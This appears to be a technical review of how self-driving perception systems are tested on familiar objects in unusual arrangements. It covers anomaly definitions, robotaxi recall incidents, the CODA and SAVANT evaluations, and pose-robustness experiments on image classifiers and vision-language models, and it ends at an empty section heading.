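# Testing self-driving perception with unusual scenes made from familiar objects

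## What makes a scene of familiar objects out of distribution

The datasets used to train self-driving cars contain many stop signs and roads, but very few images of a stop sign lying flat in the middle of a lane. Researchers create such scenes by using simulators, editing camera images and generating video, to test how a car's software responds to familiar objects in unusual arrangements.

The software under test is mainly the perception system, which turns sensor data into a list of objects, positions and road features. The data come from cameras and often from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. A detector is a model that finds objects in an image or LiDAR scan and assigns each one a class, such as car, pedestrian or stop sign. A program called the planner then uses the list to set the car's path and speed. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with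 Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a very simple version, in which a camera feeds a detector and the car halts briefly at the point on its route nearest to any stop sign the detector reports.

In a chain like that, the fallen sign can cause an error at two points. The detector may miss the sign because the camera views the plate at a steep slant, and the car then drives over a piece of metal. Alternatively, the detector may report the sign correctly, and the car then stops in the open road for a sign that no longer applies. Some newer systems have no object list in the middle because one network maps sensor data straight to steering and braking. These systems can still make either mistake, but an outsider will have a hard time telling which one occurred.

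### Rare relative to a training set

A scene is out of distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data used to train a system, so whether it is OOD depends on the training set. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) formalize this in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. They call a sensor reading x with correct label y a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. They accept that a scene therefore stops being a corner case once engineers add it to the training set.

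Lists of unusual scenes based on human judgement can be wrong for a particular driving system. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) counts a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly. But Schmidt and colleagues, criticising a similar list, point out that the existing BMW and Daimler systems that drive without constant human supervision work only in traffic jams. An empty road would therefore be more unusual for those systems than a traffic jam.

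Taken literally, P(x, y) ≈ 0 holds for nearly every camera frame, since no two frames match pixel for pixel. A coarser description is more useful, one that first lists the classes of object in the scene and then records how they stand:

p(scene) = p(objects) × p(poses and relations | objects)

The first factor is the chance that a training frame contains these classes. The second is the chance that objects of these classes are turned, placed, carried, depicted and repeated in just this way, given that the frame contains them (the bar means "given"). The numbers below are invented.

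| Scene | p(objects) | p(poses and relations given objects) | Product | Expected frames in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign upright beside a road | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 45,000 |
| Stop sign flat in the lane | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 0.00000005 | 0.05 |
| Aeroplane standing on a road | 0.0000001 | 0.5 | 0.00000005 | 0.05 |

The fallen sign and the aeroplane are equally rare in this imaginary training set, but for different reasons. The set has few pictures of aeroplanes on roads, so adding more would help. It already has 50,000 frames with a stop sign and a road, but the sign is almost always upright. Another 50,000 frames of upright signs would leave the fallen sign as rare as before.

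The factorisation is a way of sorting scenes, and a detector does not compute it. It also has a gap, because two common classes can almost never appear in the same frame, which makes the first factor small even though every object is familiar.

A small product does not guarantee a mistake either. Schmidt and colleagues observe that a known object in a strange place behaves like an unknown object if the model depends on location, and is not a corner case if the model ignores location. This seems right for the detector, but hasty as a conclusion about the whole car. A detector that ignores location will easily find the stop sign in a billboard picture, and that correct detection makes the planner brake.

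### Semantic anomalies

Elhafsi and colleagues call such scenes semantic anomalies, which they define as system-level OOD inputs that arise from an unusual "'tricky' combination of individually in-distribution observations". Their motivating cases are traffic lights carried on a truck and stop signs pictured on billboards, both of which had confused Tesla cars on public roads. It is hard to blame one component, because the lights on the truck are real traffic lights and a planner should obey signs. BDD100K, a large public driving dataset, does not separate working traffic lights from those that a driver should disregard, so a detector cannot learn the difference from its labels. Even a detector that estimated its own uncertainty perfectly could report the stop sign on a billboard with no cause for an alarm.

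That definition requires that each observation is familiar and that the combination can mislead the driving system as a whole. Because of the second requirement, a scene can be an anomaly for one system and not for another. For example, a car that checks every sign against an accurate map may not be misled by the billboard.

A more formal version comes from Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection*. Their framework, SAVANT, asks a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text, whether a driving scene is anomalous. The definition reads:

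A(Img) = 1 if some pair (oᵢ, oⱼ) in O² has R(oᵢ, oⱼ) ∉ C; otherwise A(Img) = 0

Img is one image from the car's forward-facing camera, and A is the verdict on it, 1 for a semantic anomaly and 0 for a normal scene. O is the set of objects detected in the image, o₁ to oₙ, and O² is the set of all pairs of them. R(oᵢ, oⱼ) is the relation between two objects, which may be spatial, functional or contextual. C is the expected context, meaning the constraints that govern valid arrangements on a road, and ∉ means "is not in". For the truck, R(traffic light, truck) = carried_on. That relation violates C, so A = 1. For the fallen sign, one could write R(stop sign, road) = lying_on, which also gives A = 1.

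The formula is clear about where the anomaly sits, but it has weak spots:

- O contains only detected objects. If the detector misses the fallen sign, no pair includes it, and A comes out as 0.
- R compares two objects at a time. In a crowd that fills the street, each pair of neighbouring pedestrians may stand in a perfectly ordinary relation, and what is strange is that there are four hundred of them.
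- C describes what is valid, which differs from what is common. Breitenstein and colleagues list a car parked on the sidewalk as a known object in an unusual location. In a city where drivers do this every day, local training data will be full of such cars, and the scene breaks a rule without being OOD.

C is also the one symbol that nobody writes out in full. In practice the VLM's judgement stands in for it.

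In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) go further by defining an anomaly as a mismatch between the action the scene requires and the action the car takes. Braking for a picture of a stop sign is an anomaly, and so is failing to stop for a fire hose full of water across the lane. Their catalogue has 112 scenario pairs, 42 of them based on documented incidents. Each pair puts an object in a nominal context, where the usual reaction is correct, and puts the same object or a look-alike in an OOD context, with its appearance unchanged. In the hose's nominal context, it is coiled on the fire engine. The catalogue therefore covers cars that ignore real hazards as well as cars that react to hazards that aren't there, whereas a test made only of billboards and trucks would miss the first kind of failure.

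### Ways to make familiar objects unusual

Most scenes in this research change one or more of six things.

- Pose, or how the object is turned. A small car stands at right angles to the other parked cars so as to fit a tight space, and from a distance looks as if it were pulling out.
- Place. After a storm, a tree lies across the street.
- Companions, or what else is in the scene. A temporary stop sign stands beside a traffic light that shows green.
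- Carrier. A truck transports traffic lights that are switched off.
- Depiction. A billboard shows a realistic stop sign as part of an advertisement.
- Number. A demonstration fills the road with pedestrians.

The parking, storm and demonstration examples come from Breitenstein and colleagues, who wrote them almost as stage directions so that others could record them. They classify the parked car example as an unusual sequence of events rather than an unusual single image, because the confusion clears up as the observer gets closer.

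The categories overlap. A fallen stop sign has changed both pose and place, and so has the tree. Carrier and depiction affect an object's meaning differently from pose. A traffic light carried on a truck can look just like one at a junction, and only its surroundings show that drivers don't have to obey it. A depiction is only an image of an object. LiDAR may help when a billboard shows a pedestrian, because it detects a flat surface rather than the shape of a body. It helps less with an image of a stop sign, because a real stop sign is also flat.

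### Unknown objects, bad weather and adversarial patches

Much of the literature on OOD detection is about a different problem. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for OOD detection, requires that an OOD sample not share a label with the training data. By that standard the fallen stop sign is not OOD, because "stop sign" is already a label in the training data.

The driving version of that problem is anomaly segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels or 3D points that belong to unexpected objects. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) provides a road dataset for this task with both LiDAR and camera data. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, describes the targets as things that have never been seen before. It also notes that Fishyscapes, an early benchmark, filtered out images in which the anomaly was a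 bicycle or a child. Those images showed familiar objects in the wrong place, so they are closer to this report's subject than the images that were kept.

The two problems also produce different errors. A model with a fixed list of classes tends to mislabel an unknown object as one of them, as *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) explains for models that label the 3D space around a car. In a semantic anomaly, the car can react wrongly even when the label is right.

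Whether an object is unknown depends on the training set. MS-COCO, a general collection of photographs, contains aeroplanes, but Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, does not. An aeroplane on the road is therefore an unknown object for a detector trained on Cityscapes, but a familiar object in a very strange place for one trained on MS-COCO.

A change in weather or camera alters how everything in a scene looks but not how it is arranged. Breitenstein and colleagues give piles of snow, a leaf on the windshield and broken pixels as examples. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the labels stay the same. They contrast it with semantic shift, in which new classes appear. Odd arrangements of familiar objects fit neither term well, and Schmidt and colleagues list a known object in an unusual location under both in their comparison table. SAVANT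 also uses its label more broadly than its formula suggests, since it treats weather, lighting and visibility as one of four layers in which an anomaly may occur.

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker computes by adjusting its pixels until a detector's output is wrong. A patch on a stop sign might make the detector report a speed limit, although the sign is where it should be and any driver can read it. The billboard sign, by contrast, requires neither an attacker nor a detector error. A patched sign in its normal place is not a semantic anomaly in the sense of Elhafsi and colleagues. Adejumo and colleagues draw the line less sharply and include a category for adversarial projections in their catalogue.

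### Three hard cases

An overturned bus is a borderline case of a familiar object. Buses are common, but the camera may face the underside, with its axles and exhaust, which hardly any training image shows. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for VLMs, counts an object as OOD when it appears in a variant or anomalous form that deviates from its typical one, so the bus qualifies. The bus fits the definition by Elhafsi and colleagues less well, because the view of the bus is strange in itself, not just in combination with the road. The likely failure is that the detector does not recognise the bus. It seems best to call this an OOD scene with a familiar object, and to keep "semantic anomaly" for scenes in which each part would be easy to recognise alone.

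A sign that is bent or half covered in rust falls further outside this category. Only its appearance has changed; it stands in its usual place and drivers must still obey it, so the right action is the same. If its pole breaks and the sign lies in the road, its pose and place have changed too, and it becomes the kind of case described at the start of this section.

The person in a stop-sign shirt is a clear semantic anomaly because the sign is only a depiction. Adejumo and colleagues include a stop symbol on clothing among their generated videos. A car should disregard the shirt and respond to the person as it would to any pedestrian. But it has to stop for a school crossing guard holding up a stop sign, even though the objects and their positions are nearly the same. In SAVANT's notation, the two scenes differ only in whether R(stop sign, person) is worn_by or held_by, a distinction that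 is hard for a detector that returns only boxes and class names.

### Two difficulties with the definition

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial system's training data contain, because driving companies generally don't publish them. A company whose car once braked for a billboard may since have collected hundreds of examples of billboards, so by Schmidt and colleagues' definition the scene may no longer be a corner case for that company. It is safer to claim that a scene is rare in a named public dataset. Elhafsi and colleagues can support such a claim for their detectors, which were trained on MS-COCO, because anyone can search that dataset for fallen stop signs.

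Lin and colleagues face the same obstacle with VLMs, most of which are closed or released with their parameters but not their training data. They used two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each image matches the name of an object in it, and put the pairs that both models flagged into a hard set. Most of the VLMs they tested were 20 to 30% less accurate on the hard set than on ordinary pairs. For open models they also estimated the overlap with the training data, but for closed ones they treated the drop in accuracy as the evidence that the images are OOD. This reasoning is nearly circular, because if failure is the evidence that a scene is OOD, we learn little from finding that models fail on OOD scenes. The drop shows that the pairs are difficult, but they could be difficult for other reasons, such as small or half-hidden objects.

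Models trained on web data may also have seen the famous examples. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this problem with simpler images. ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test, adds blur, noise and similar defects to photographs, but pictures with such defects are easy to find in LAION, a huge collection of images from the web. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure rather than robustness. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tests this more directly. It trains CLIP on parts of LAION that contain none of the test images' visual styles, and finds that examples in those styles had accounted for a significant portion of CLIP's performance.

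Driving scenes used as tests may also appear in a model's training data. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested an early OpenAI VLM on images from public datasets and the internet in *On the Road with GPT-4V(ision)*, and they concede that some of the images may overlap with its training data. The truck with the traffic lights is a riskier test image than most, because news sites and research papers have published it with an explanation of what went wrong.

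Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using distortions too artificial to be common on the web, such as a photograph rebuilt as a mosaic of other photographs. Researchers who want scenes that could occur on a road have fewer options. They can build a new truck with new lights in a new street, which rules out a copied image, but the story of the truck is still on the web. A correct explanation of the new scene is therefore not enough to tell whether a VLM worked out the relation between light and truck or reproduced a familiar caption.

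## Incidents and photographs from public roads

An encounter on a public road shows that a scene can occur, but the records of such encounters vary greatly in quality. Some are recall notices in which a company explained the failure to a regulator, while others are little more than a driver's video.

A record is most useful if it identifies which part of the system failed: detection, classification, prediction of how an object will move, or planning. In the table, "unsettled" means that the public record does not show which of these parts failed.

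| Incident | Familiar object | What was unusual | Part that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla cars and a truck carrying traffic lights | Traffic light | The lights were cargo | Unsettled |
| Tesla cars and a billboard | Stop sign | The sign was a picture | Unsettled |
| Robotaxis at fire scenes in San Francisco | Road, perhaps the hose | A hose in use lay across the lane | Unsettled |
| Waymo car in flood water, 2026 | Traffic lane | Water covered it | Planning, or the judgement of depth |
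| Waymo cars in freeway construction zones, 2026 | Freeway lane | Construction work | Unsettled |
| Waymo cars and school buses, autumn 2025 | School bus, stop sign | A vehicle carried a sign that drivers had to obey | Prediction, then planning |
| Waymo car and a school bus, January 2026 | School bus, stop sign | The same | Unsettled |
| Uber test car in Arizona, 2018 | Pedestrian, bicycle | The pedestrian pushed the bicycle across the road | Classification and prediction |
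| Tesla car in Taiwan, 2020 | Truck | It lay on its side across the lanes | Unsettled |
| Waymo cars and a towed pickup, 2023 | Pickup, tow truck | The pickup faced backwards, at an angle | Prediction |

### Traffic lights, stop signs and fire hoses

The two Tesla cases are the best known but among the worst documented. Most of the evidence is drivers' own video, which shows how the car reacted but not what its software computed. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) states that the lights on the truck led to premature stops and lists both perception and planning as affected, but it provides no vehicle log for the case. It also lists a case in which a car stopped in flowing traffic because of stop signs printed on the rear of a truck.

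The record on fire hoses is also weak. Adejumo and colleagues, whose catalogue of scenario pairs draws partly on incidents, cite a December 2023 National Public Radio report in which San Francisco fire crews complained of repeated interference by driverless cars. In their catalogue, the car mistakes the hose for debris and drives over it. That would be a classification error, but it describes a test scenario, not an investigator's finding. A car could also fail to detect a flat hose, or recognise it but have no rule against crossing it. Hoses may not count as familiar objects either, since few driving datasets label them.

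### Flooded roads and construction zones

Recall notices are more informative. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes Part 573 reports, in which manufacturers describe a defect and its remedy. The explanations below therefore come from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio, that the flood swept the car away, and that no one was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

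This account rules out the simplest explanation, that the detector missed the water. The two remaining explanations are that the software classified the water as too deep but slowed the car instead of stopping it, and that its depth estimate was uncertain. The phrase "potentially untraversable" fits both, and the form's field for the cause is empty. Waymo's interim remedy, which used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, doesn't show which explanation is right either.

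A flooded lane may not be a semantic anomaly, because water changes the surface of the road more than it rearranges the objects on it. The incident is still relevant to the design of such tests, because this car would have passed a test that scored only detection.

A second recall, in July 2026, concerned freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars may enter these zones at speed because they wrongly prioritise avoiding other hazards "and/or" fail to recognise the zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error.

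### Stopped school buses

An American school bus picking up children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. The scene resembles the truck with the traffic lights, since in both a vehicle carries a device that normally controls traffic, but a car should ignore the truck's lights and stop for the bus. A rule to ignore all signs and lights on vehicles would solve the truck problem but cause the car to drive past the school bus.

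The only incident listed in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the notice that opened the federal investigation in October 2025, is a media report from Atlanta. By December Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles and given an unusually detailed explanation, which appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The failure had four steps:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the bus.
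2. A new method for predicting what other road users intend, released on 20 August 2025, led the software to conclude that the car was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. An older feature, meant to keep Waymo cars from holding up buses, then took effect.
4. The car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

So the car had detected the bus and responded to it, but its prediction was wrong, and its planner ranked getting out of the way above staying where it was. Neither would have caused the problem alone, because the older feature had not caused it before the August release. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it had updated every car by 17 November.

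*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus in a way that the recall notice does not explain. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the incident from video. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

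A person made the final error in this incident. It is less clear why the software needed human confirmation. The lights were flashing in clear daylight, so classification may have been uncertain, or the company may require confirmation at every bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. To a bystander, this incident would look just like those of the previous autumn, although it happened differently. A test that recorded only whether the car passed the bus would not distinguish them either.

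In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### Three older cases

In the oldest and best-documented of the three cases, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's 2019 crash report, which drew on the car's data, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and then labelled her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier track when predicting her path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. It also made no allowance for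 pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. People and bicycles are both common in training data, but the software did not consistently label a person pushing a bicycle.

In June 2020 a Tesla Model 3 drove into the roof of a truck that lay on its side across a highway in Taiwan. The driver reportedly said that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The public evidence, mainly traffic-camera footage, is consistent with the detector failing to recognise a truck from that angle, but also with the system having detected something but not acted on it.

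In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle across two lanes. The cars had detected the pickup, but Waymo said their software predicted its motion wrongly because the pickup and the tow truck stayed pointed in different directions. Waymo recalled the software in February 2024.

### CODA and the problem of choosing photographs

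Incidents are few, so researchers have also searched existing recordings for odd scenes. *CODA*, a 2022 dataset by Li, Chen and colleagues, contains 1,500 scenes selected from three driving datasets, with 5,937 labelled objects. Each object had to be blocking the car's path or about to block it, and had to be either from a novel class or a novel example of a common class.

More than 90% of the objects belong to the paper's "novel" classes, and fewer than 600 belong to its common classes. The common classes are only pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks, trams and tricycles, so traffic cones and barriers count as novel. Objects of that kind make up the majority of CODA. If a traffic cone counts as familiar, then, most of CODA shows familiar objects. Many of these stand where cones usually stand, so those scenes are not unusual arrangements.

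The search method also tends to exclude familiar objects in odd arrangements. For the largest source, with about a million scenes, a program grouped LiDAR points into objects, removed the background, and then deleted every object that an existing detector recognised as a common class. An overturned truck would therefore remain only if the detector failed to recognise it. The typical semantic anomaly is a correctly recognised object in a misleading place, so this filter would delete it.

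The CODA paper tested detectors by average recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, averaged over several standards for how well its box must fit. The best detector was trained on BDD100K, where it scored 40.4%. It scored 12.8% on CODA, and 27.5% on CODA's common classes alone. So detectors do worse on familiar classes too, but the filter kept many of these objects because a detector had missed them. The scenes also come from other countries than the training images, which could account for part of the drop.

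### SAVANT

Brusnicki and colleagues started from a larger collection of 9,640 images, also under the name CODA, and asked a different question of each: is the scene as a whole anomalous? SAVANT divides a scene into four layers:

- Street: the shape of the road, its surface and its lane markings.
- Infrastructure: signs, signals and barriers.
- Movable objects: vehicles, pedestrians and anything else that moves.
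- Environment: weather, lighting and visibility.

In the first phase, a VLM receives the image four times and is prompted to describe a different layer each time. In the second phase, it receives the image again with the four descriptions, checks each layer and the relations between layers, and classifies the scene as normal or anomalous. For the traffic lights on the truck, the infrastructure description should include "traffic lights" and the description of movable objects should include "truck", so the model should be able to detect the conflict when it compares the two.

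Gemini-2.0-Flash-Exp, a Google VLM, produced the first set of labels. Two people then reviewed and corrected the labels for 5,078 images, and 1,020 of these images, half normal and half anomalous, became the test set. The table gives results for the same Gemini model and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that was trained further on the remaining corrected images. The last column can be calculated from the two before it because half the test images are normal.

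| Method | Queries per image | Accuracy | Anomalies caught | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, plain yes-or-no question | 1 | 73% | 62% | 16% |
| Gemini, layered question without descriptions | 1 | 78% | 94% | 38% |
| Gemini, full SAVANT | 5 | 85% | 90% | 20% |
| Gemini, SAVANT with automatically tuned prompts | 5 | 88% | 90% | 14% |
| Qwen, before further training | 1 | 55% | 48% | 38% |
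| Qwen, after further training | 1 | 94% | 91% | 3% |

In the second row, a question that names the four layers raises the catch rate from 62% to 94% but more than doubles the false alarms, so part of the gain comes from the model's greater tendency to answer "anomalous". The written descriptions are worth including because they bring the false alarms down again. Small models gain less. Compared with the plain question, full SAVANT raised the accuracy of the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 55% to 59% but lowered that of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 50% to 45%.

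The labels give some reason to doubt the 94% score. Reviewers who start from a plausible machine-written label tend to leave it unchanged, so the test set may retain some of Gemini's judgements. That would favour Gemini, and also Qwen, which was trained on labels made in the same way. The score also does not measure performance on odd arrangements alone, since 18.3% of the anomalous images among the 5,078 have an anomaly in the environment layer.

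A test set that is half anomalies also makes any monitor look better than it would on roads, where anomalies are rarer. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 contains an anomaly. In a million frames, the trained Qwen model would catch about 91 of the 100 anomalies and raise about 30,000 false alarms, more than 300 for each true one. Speed is less of a problem for this model, which takes 0.08 seconds per image. The five Gemini queries take 17.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 250 metres.

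### Twelve failures shown to language models

Loukas and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by collecting 12 cases that people had publicly reported as failures of automated cars. Besides the two trucks described above, they include a car with cyclists pictured on its rear, flags that a system mistook for traffic lights, and a police officer directing traffic by hand. Some cases are weaker evidence of real failures on the road. Five of the 12 are described only as scenes that may or can mislead a car, and one features a pedestrian dummy behind a curtain of water, which suggests a staged test.

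In this study, a detector called OWL-ViT, which searches an image for whatever a text phrase describes, produced a list of objects. Four language models read the list without seeing the images, and had to answer "Normal" or "Anomaly" and state their confidence. The results table shows "Anomaly" for all 48 combinations of model and case, with confidence from 5% to 95%. Ten of the values are below 50%, and it is unclear what an anomaly with 5% confidence means. For the truck with the traffic lights, the four values were 85%, 60%, 18% and 85%.

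Even the high values are weak evidence, for two reasons. OWL-ViT was given a phrase for each anomaly, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", so the detector searched for the answer and the language model read it. A car on the road would not have that phrase in advance. The results also include no normal scenes, so a program that always answered "Anomaly" would have scored 12 out of 12.

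### Frequency and cause

These records show that odd arrangements of familiar objects occur and that cars have reacted wrongly to some of them, but they give almost no indication of how often. Incidents become public when someone films them, issues a citation or is hurt, and the uneventful encounters go uncounted. School buses come closest to an exception, because buses in Austin carry cameras. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the United States. Dividing Austin's 23 violations by that figure gives no meaningful rate, because the violations come from only one city. The figure does suggest that these cars often encounter stopped school buses, and that the best-recorded failures may not involve an OOD scene.

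Photograph collections cannot show how common unusual scenes are. CODA kept 1,057 of the roughly one million scenes in its largest source, or about 0.1%, but that share depends on how strict the filter was, and most of what it counts is roadside equipment. Of SAVANT's 5,078 images, 60.9% are anomalous because the collection they came from had already been searched for unusual scenes.

Causes are just as hard to establish. The pickup in Phoenix faced backwards, stood at an angle, occupied parts of two lanes and hung from another vehicle. Waymo blamed the mismatch in direction, and it could test this by replaying the scene from its logs with the pickup turned straight. That would be a matched control scene, a copy that lacks only the unusual feature. Outsiders have no such copy. The closest public example is the school-bus recall, where Waymo could compare its cars before and after the August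 release. That comparison changes the software but keeps the kind of scene the same, so it explains why the failures began but not which feature of the scene triggered them. Photographs have the same limitation. For example, no matching picture shows the truck that carried traffic lights driving down the same street empty.

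## Recognition experiments that change an object's pose or its companions

Rendered images can provide the matched control scenes that road incidents lack. A researcher can tip an object over while keeping the camera, light and background the same. If the model's answer changes, the new pose caused the change.

These experiments mostly use everyday images, not driving scenes. They measure whether a model can find or name an object, but don't include a planner, which could react wrongly even when the model identifies the object correctly. They can therefore help explain why a car misses an overturned truck, but not why it brakes for a billboard it has correctly recognized.

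### Searching for poses that fool a classifier

Alcorn, Li and colleagues ran the classic pose experiment in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019). They bought 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. Each object belongs to one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They rendered each object on a plain background and showed the images to Inception-v3, a widely used Google classifier, which names what an image shows without locating it. From ordinary angles, it labelled 83% of the renders correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's own test photographs, so the artificial look alone did not impair its accuracy.

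Six numbers describe a pose: three for the object's position and three for its rotation (yaw, pitch and roll). Random search draws all six at random, renders the image and records the label. A guided search instead picks a wrong label t and looks for the pose that makes the classifier most confident in it:

w* = argmax over w of f_t(R(w))

Here w is the set of numbers that describe the object's pose, R(w) is the rendered image and f_t is the probability that the classifier gives to label t. The program nudges each number slightly up and down to measure the effect, then moves the object in the direction that makes the wrong label more likely, and repeats this 100 times. For the median pair of object and wrong label, this guided search succeeded in 92% of trials and a version of random search succeeded in 78%.

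For the median object, Inception-v3 gave the right label in only 3.09% of random poses. This is a poor guide to failure rates on roads, because the random poses included upside-down buses as often as upright ones, as well as distant views, in which the classifier was rarely right. The team's sensitivity test is more relevant. It started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one pose parameter at a time. For a typical object, a change in pitch of about 8 degrees was enough to cause an error. Inception-v3 made similar errors on real photographs, labelling an overturned school bus as a snowplow with 92% confidence.

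Alcorn and colleagues then took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence and showed them to other models. AlexNet and ResNet-50, two classifiers trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3, got 99.9% and 99.4% of them wrong. YOLOv3, a detector trained on MS-COCO, got 75.5% wrong on the 13 objects whose classes appear in both datasets. AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the classifier figures show that these models failed on almost every pose, but are only weak evidence that particular poses are hard for all of them.

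After the team retrained AlexNet with misclassified poses added to its training data, its error on random poses of the 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned what those particular 3D models look like from every side. A detector trained on one 3D model of a fallen stop sign should therefore be tested on a different model of the sign.

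### Unusual poses and newer models

By 2024, some models had become better at recognizing rotated objects. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used images of 51 everyday objects, rendered without a background, both upright and rotated. People and models chose between two names for each image, so guessing would give 50%. With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google VLM, reached 97.7%, but the best of five pure vision networks reached only 70.1%. The GPT-4 and Claude models in the study also did significantly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

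Another network, EfficientNet, had already failed on about half of the rotated images, which could bias the test against networks. On the other half, the best vision network still scored only 82%, while people were nearly perfect. In earlier work that Ollikka and colleagues cite, EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses. That is far below Inception-v3's 97% failure rate, but the difference isn't a precise measure of progress because Alcorn and colleagues also varied position and distance and used different objects. Gemini's score isn't a precise measure either, because choosing between two names is much easier than choosing among 1,000.

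A model with a high average score can still fail on poses found by deliberately searching for failures. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) describes a way to find such poses from a single photograph, without a 3D model of the object, and reports that they can severely reduce VLMs' performance on several tasks.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested a different skill, judging the pose itself. Nine open VLMs averaged 84.2% accuracy at detecting whether an object had rotated. On two tasks that depended on the size of the rotation, they averaged 37.1% and 39.2%, while people scored 93.3% and 88.9%. Guessing would give 33.3%. Proprietary models did better but showed the same pattern. This weakness matters for a VLM used as a monitor, a separate model that watches the driving system for scenes or actions that look wrong. Such a VLM could name a stop sign correctly but be unable to tell whether the sign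 is leaning or has fallen over.

Results from rendered images may also overstate a model's ability. *PoseBench* (2026) measures how well vision models' internal features can retrieve an image of an object in the same pose, with 1 as a perfect score. DINOv3, a recent model trained without labels, scored 0.912 on rendered templates and 0.692 on real images. Retrieving a pose is a different task from naming an object, but the drop is a reason for caution about pose experiments that use only rendered images.

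### Measuring which objects usually appear together

To study companions, researchers first need a measure of which ones are unusual. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two classes share an image with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / (−ln p(a, b))

Here p(a) is the share of images that contain class a, p(b) is the same for class b, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images contain a stop sign, 1,000 contain a truck and 5 contain both. Then p(a) = 0.02, p(b) = 0.1 and p(a, b) = 0.0005. If the classes were independent, 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 of the images, or 20 images, would contain both. The ratio of the actual share to the expected share is 0.0005 / 0.002 = 0.25, and NPMI = ln(0.25) / 7.60 ≈ −0.18. The table varies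 only the number of images that contain both classes.

| Images with both | Ratio to chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.59 |

In the last row, every stop sign has a truck nearby, but the score stays below 1 because most trucks appear without a stop sign. Dividing by −ln p(a, b) keeps the score between −1 and 1, so rare and common classes can be compared. The logarithm is undefined for pairs that never share an image, and Gairola and colleagues treat these pairs as the most atypical.

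NPMI was computed for pairs of the 80 MS-COCO classes, using about 117,000 training images. It is high for a toaster and a microwave and low for a toaster and a car. A toaster and a giraffe never appear together in these images. Five people who were given only the class names rated how often 200 of the pairs occur together in real scenes, and their ratings largely agreed with NPMI (rank correlation 0.81).

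### The gap in real photographs

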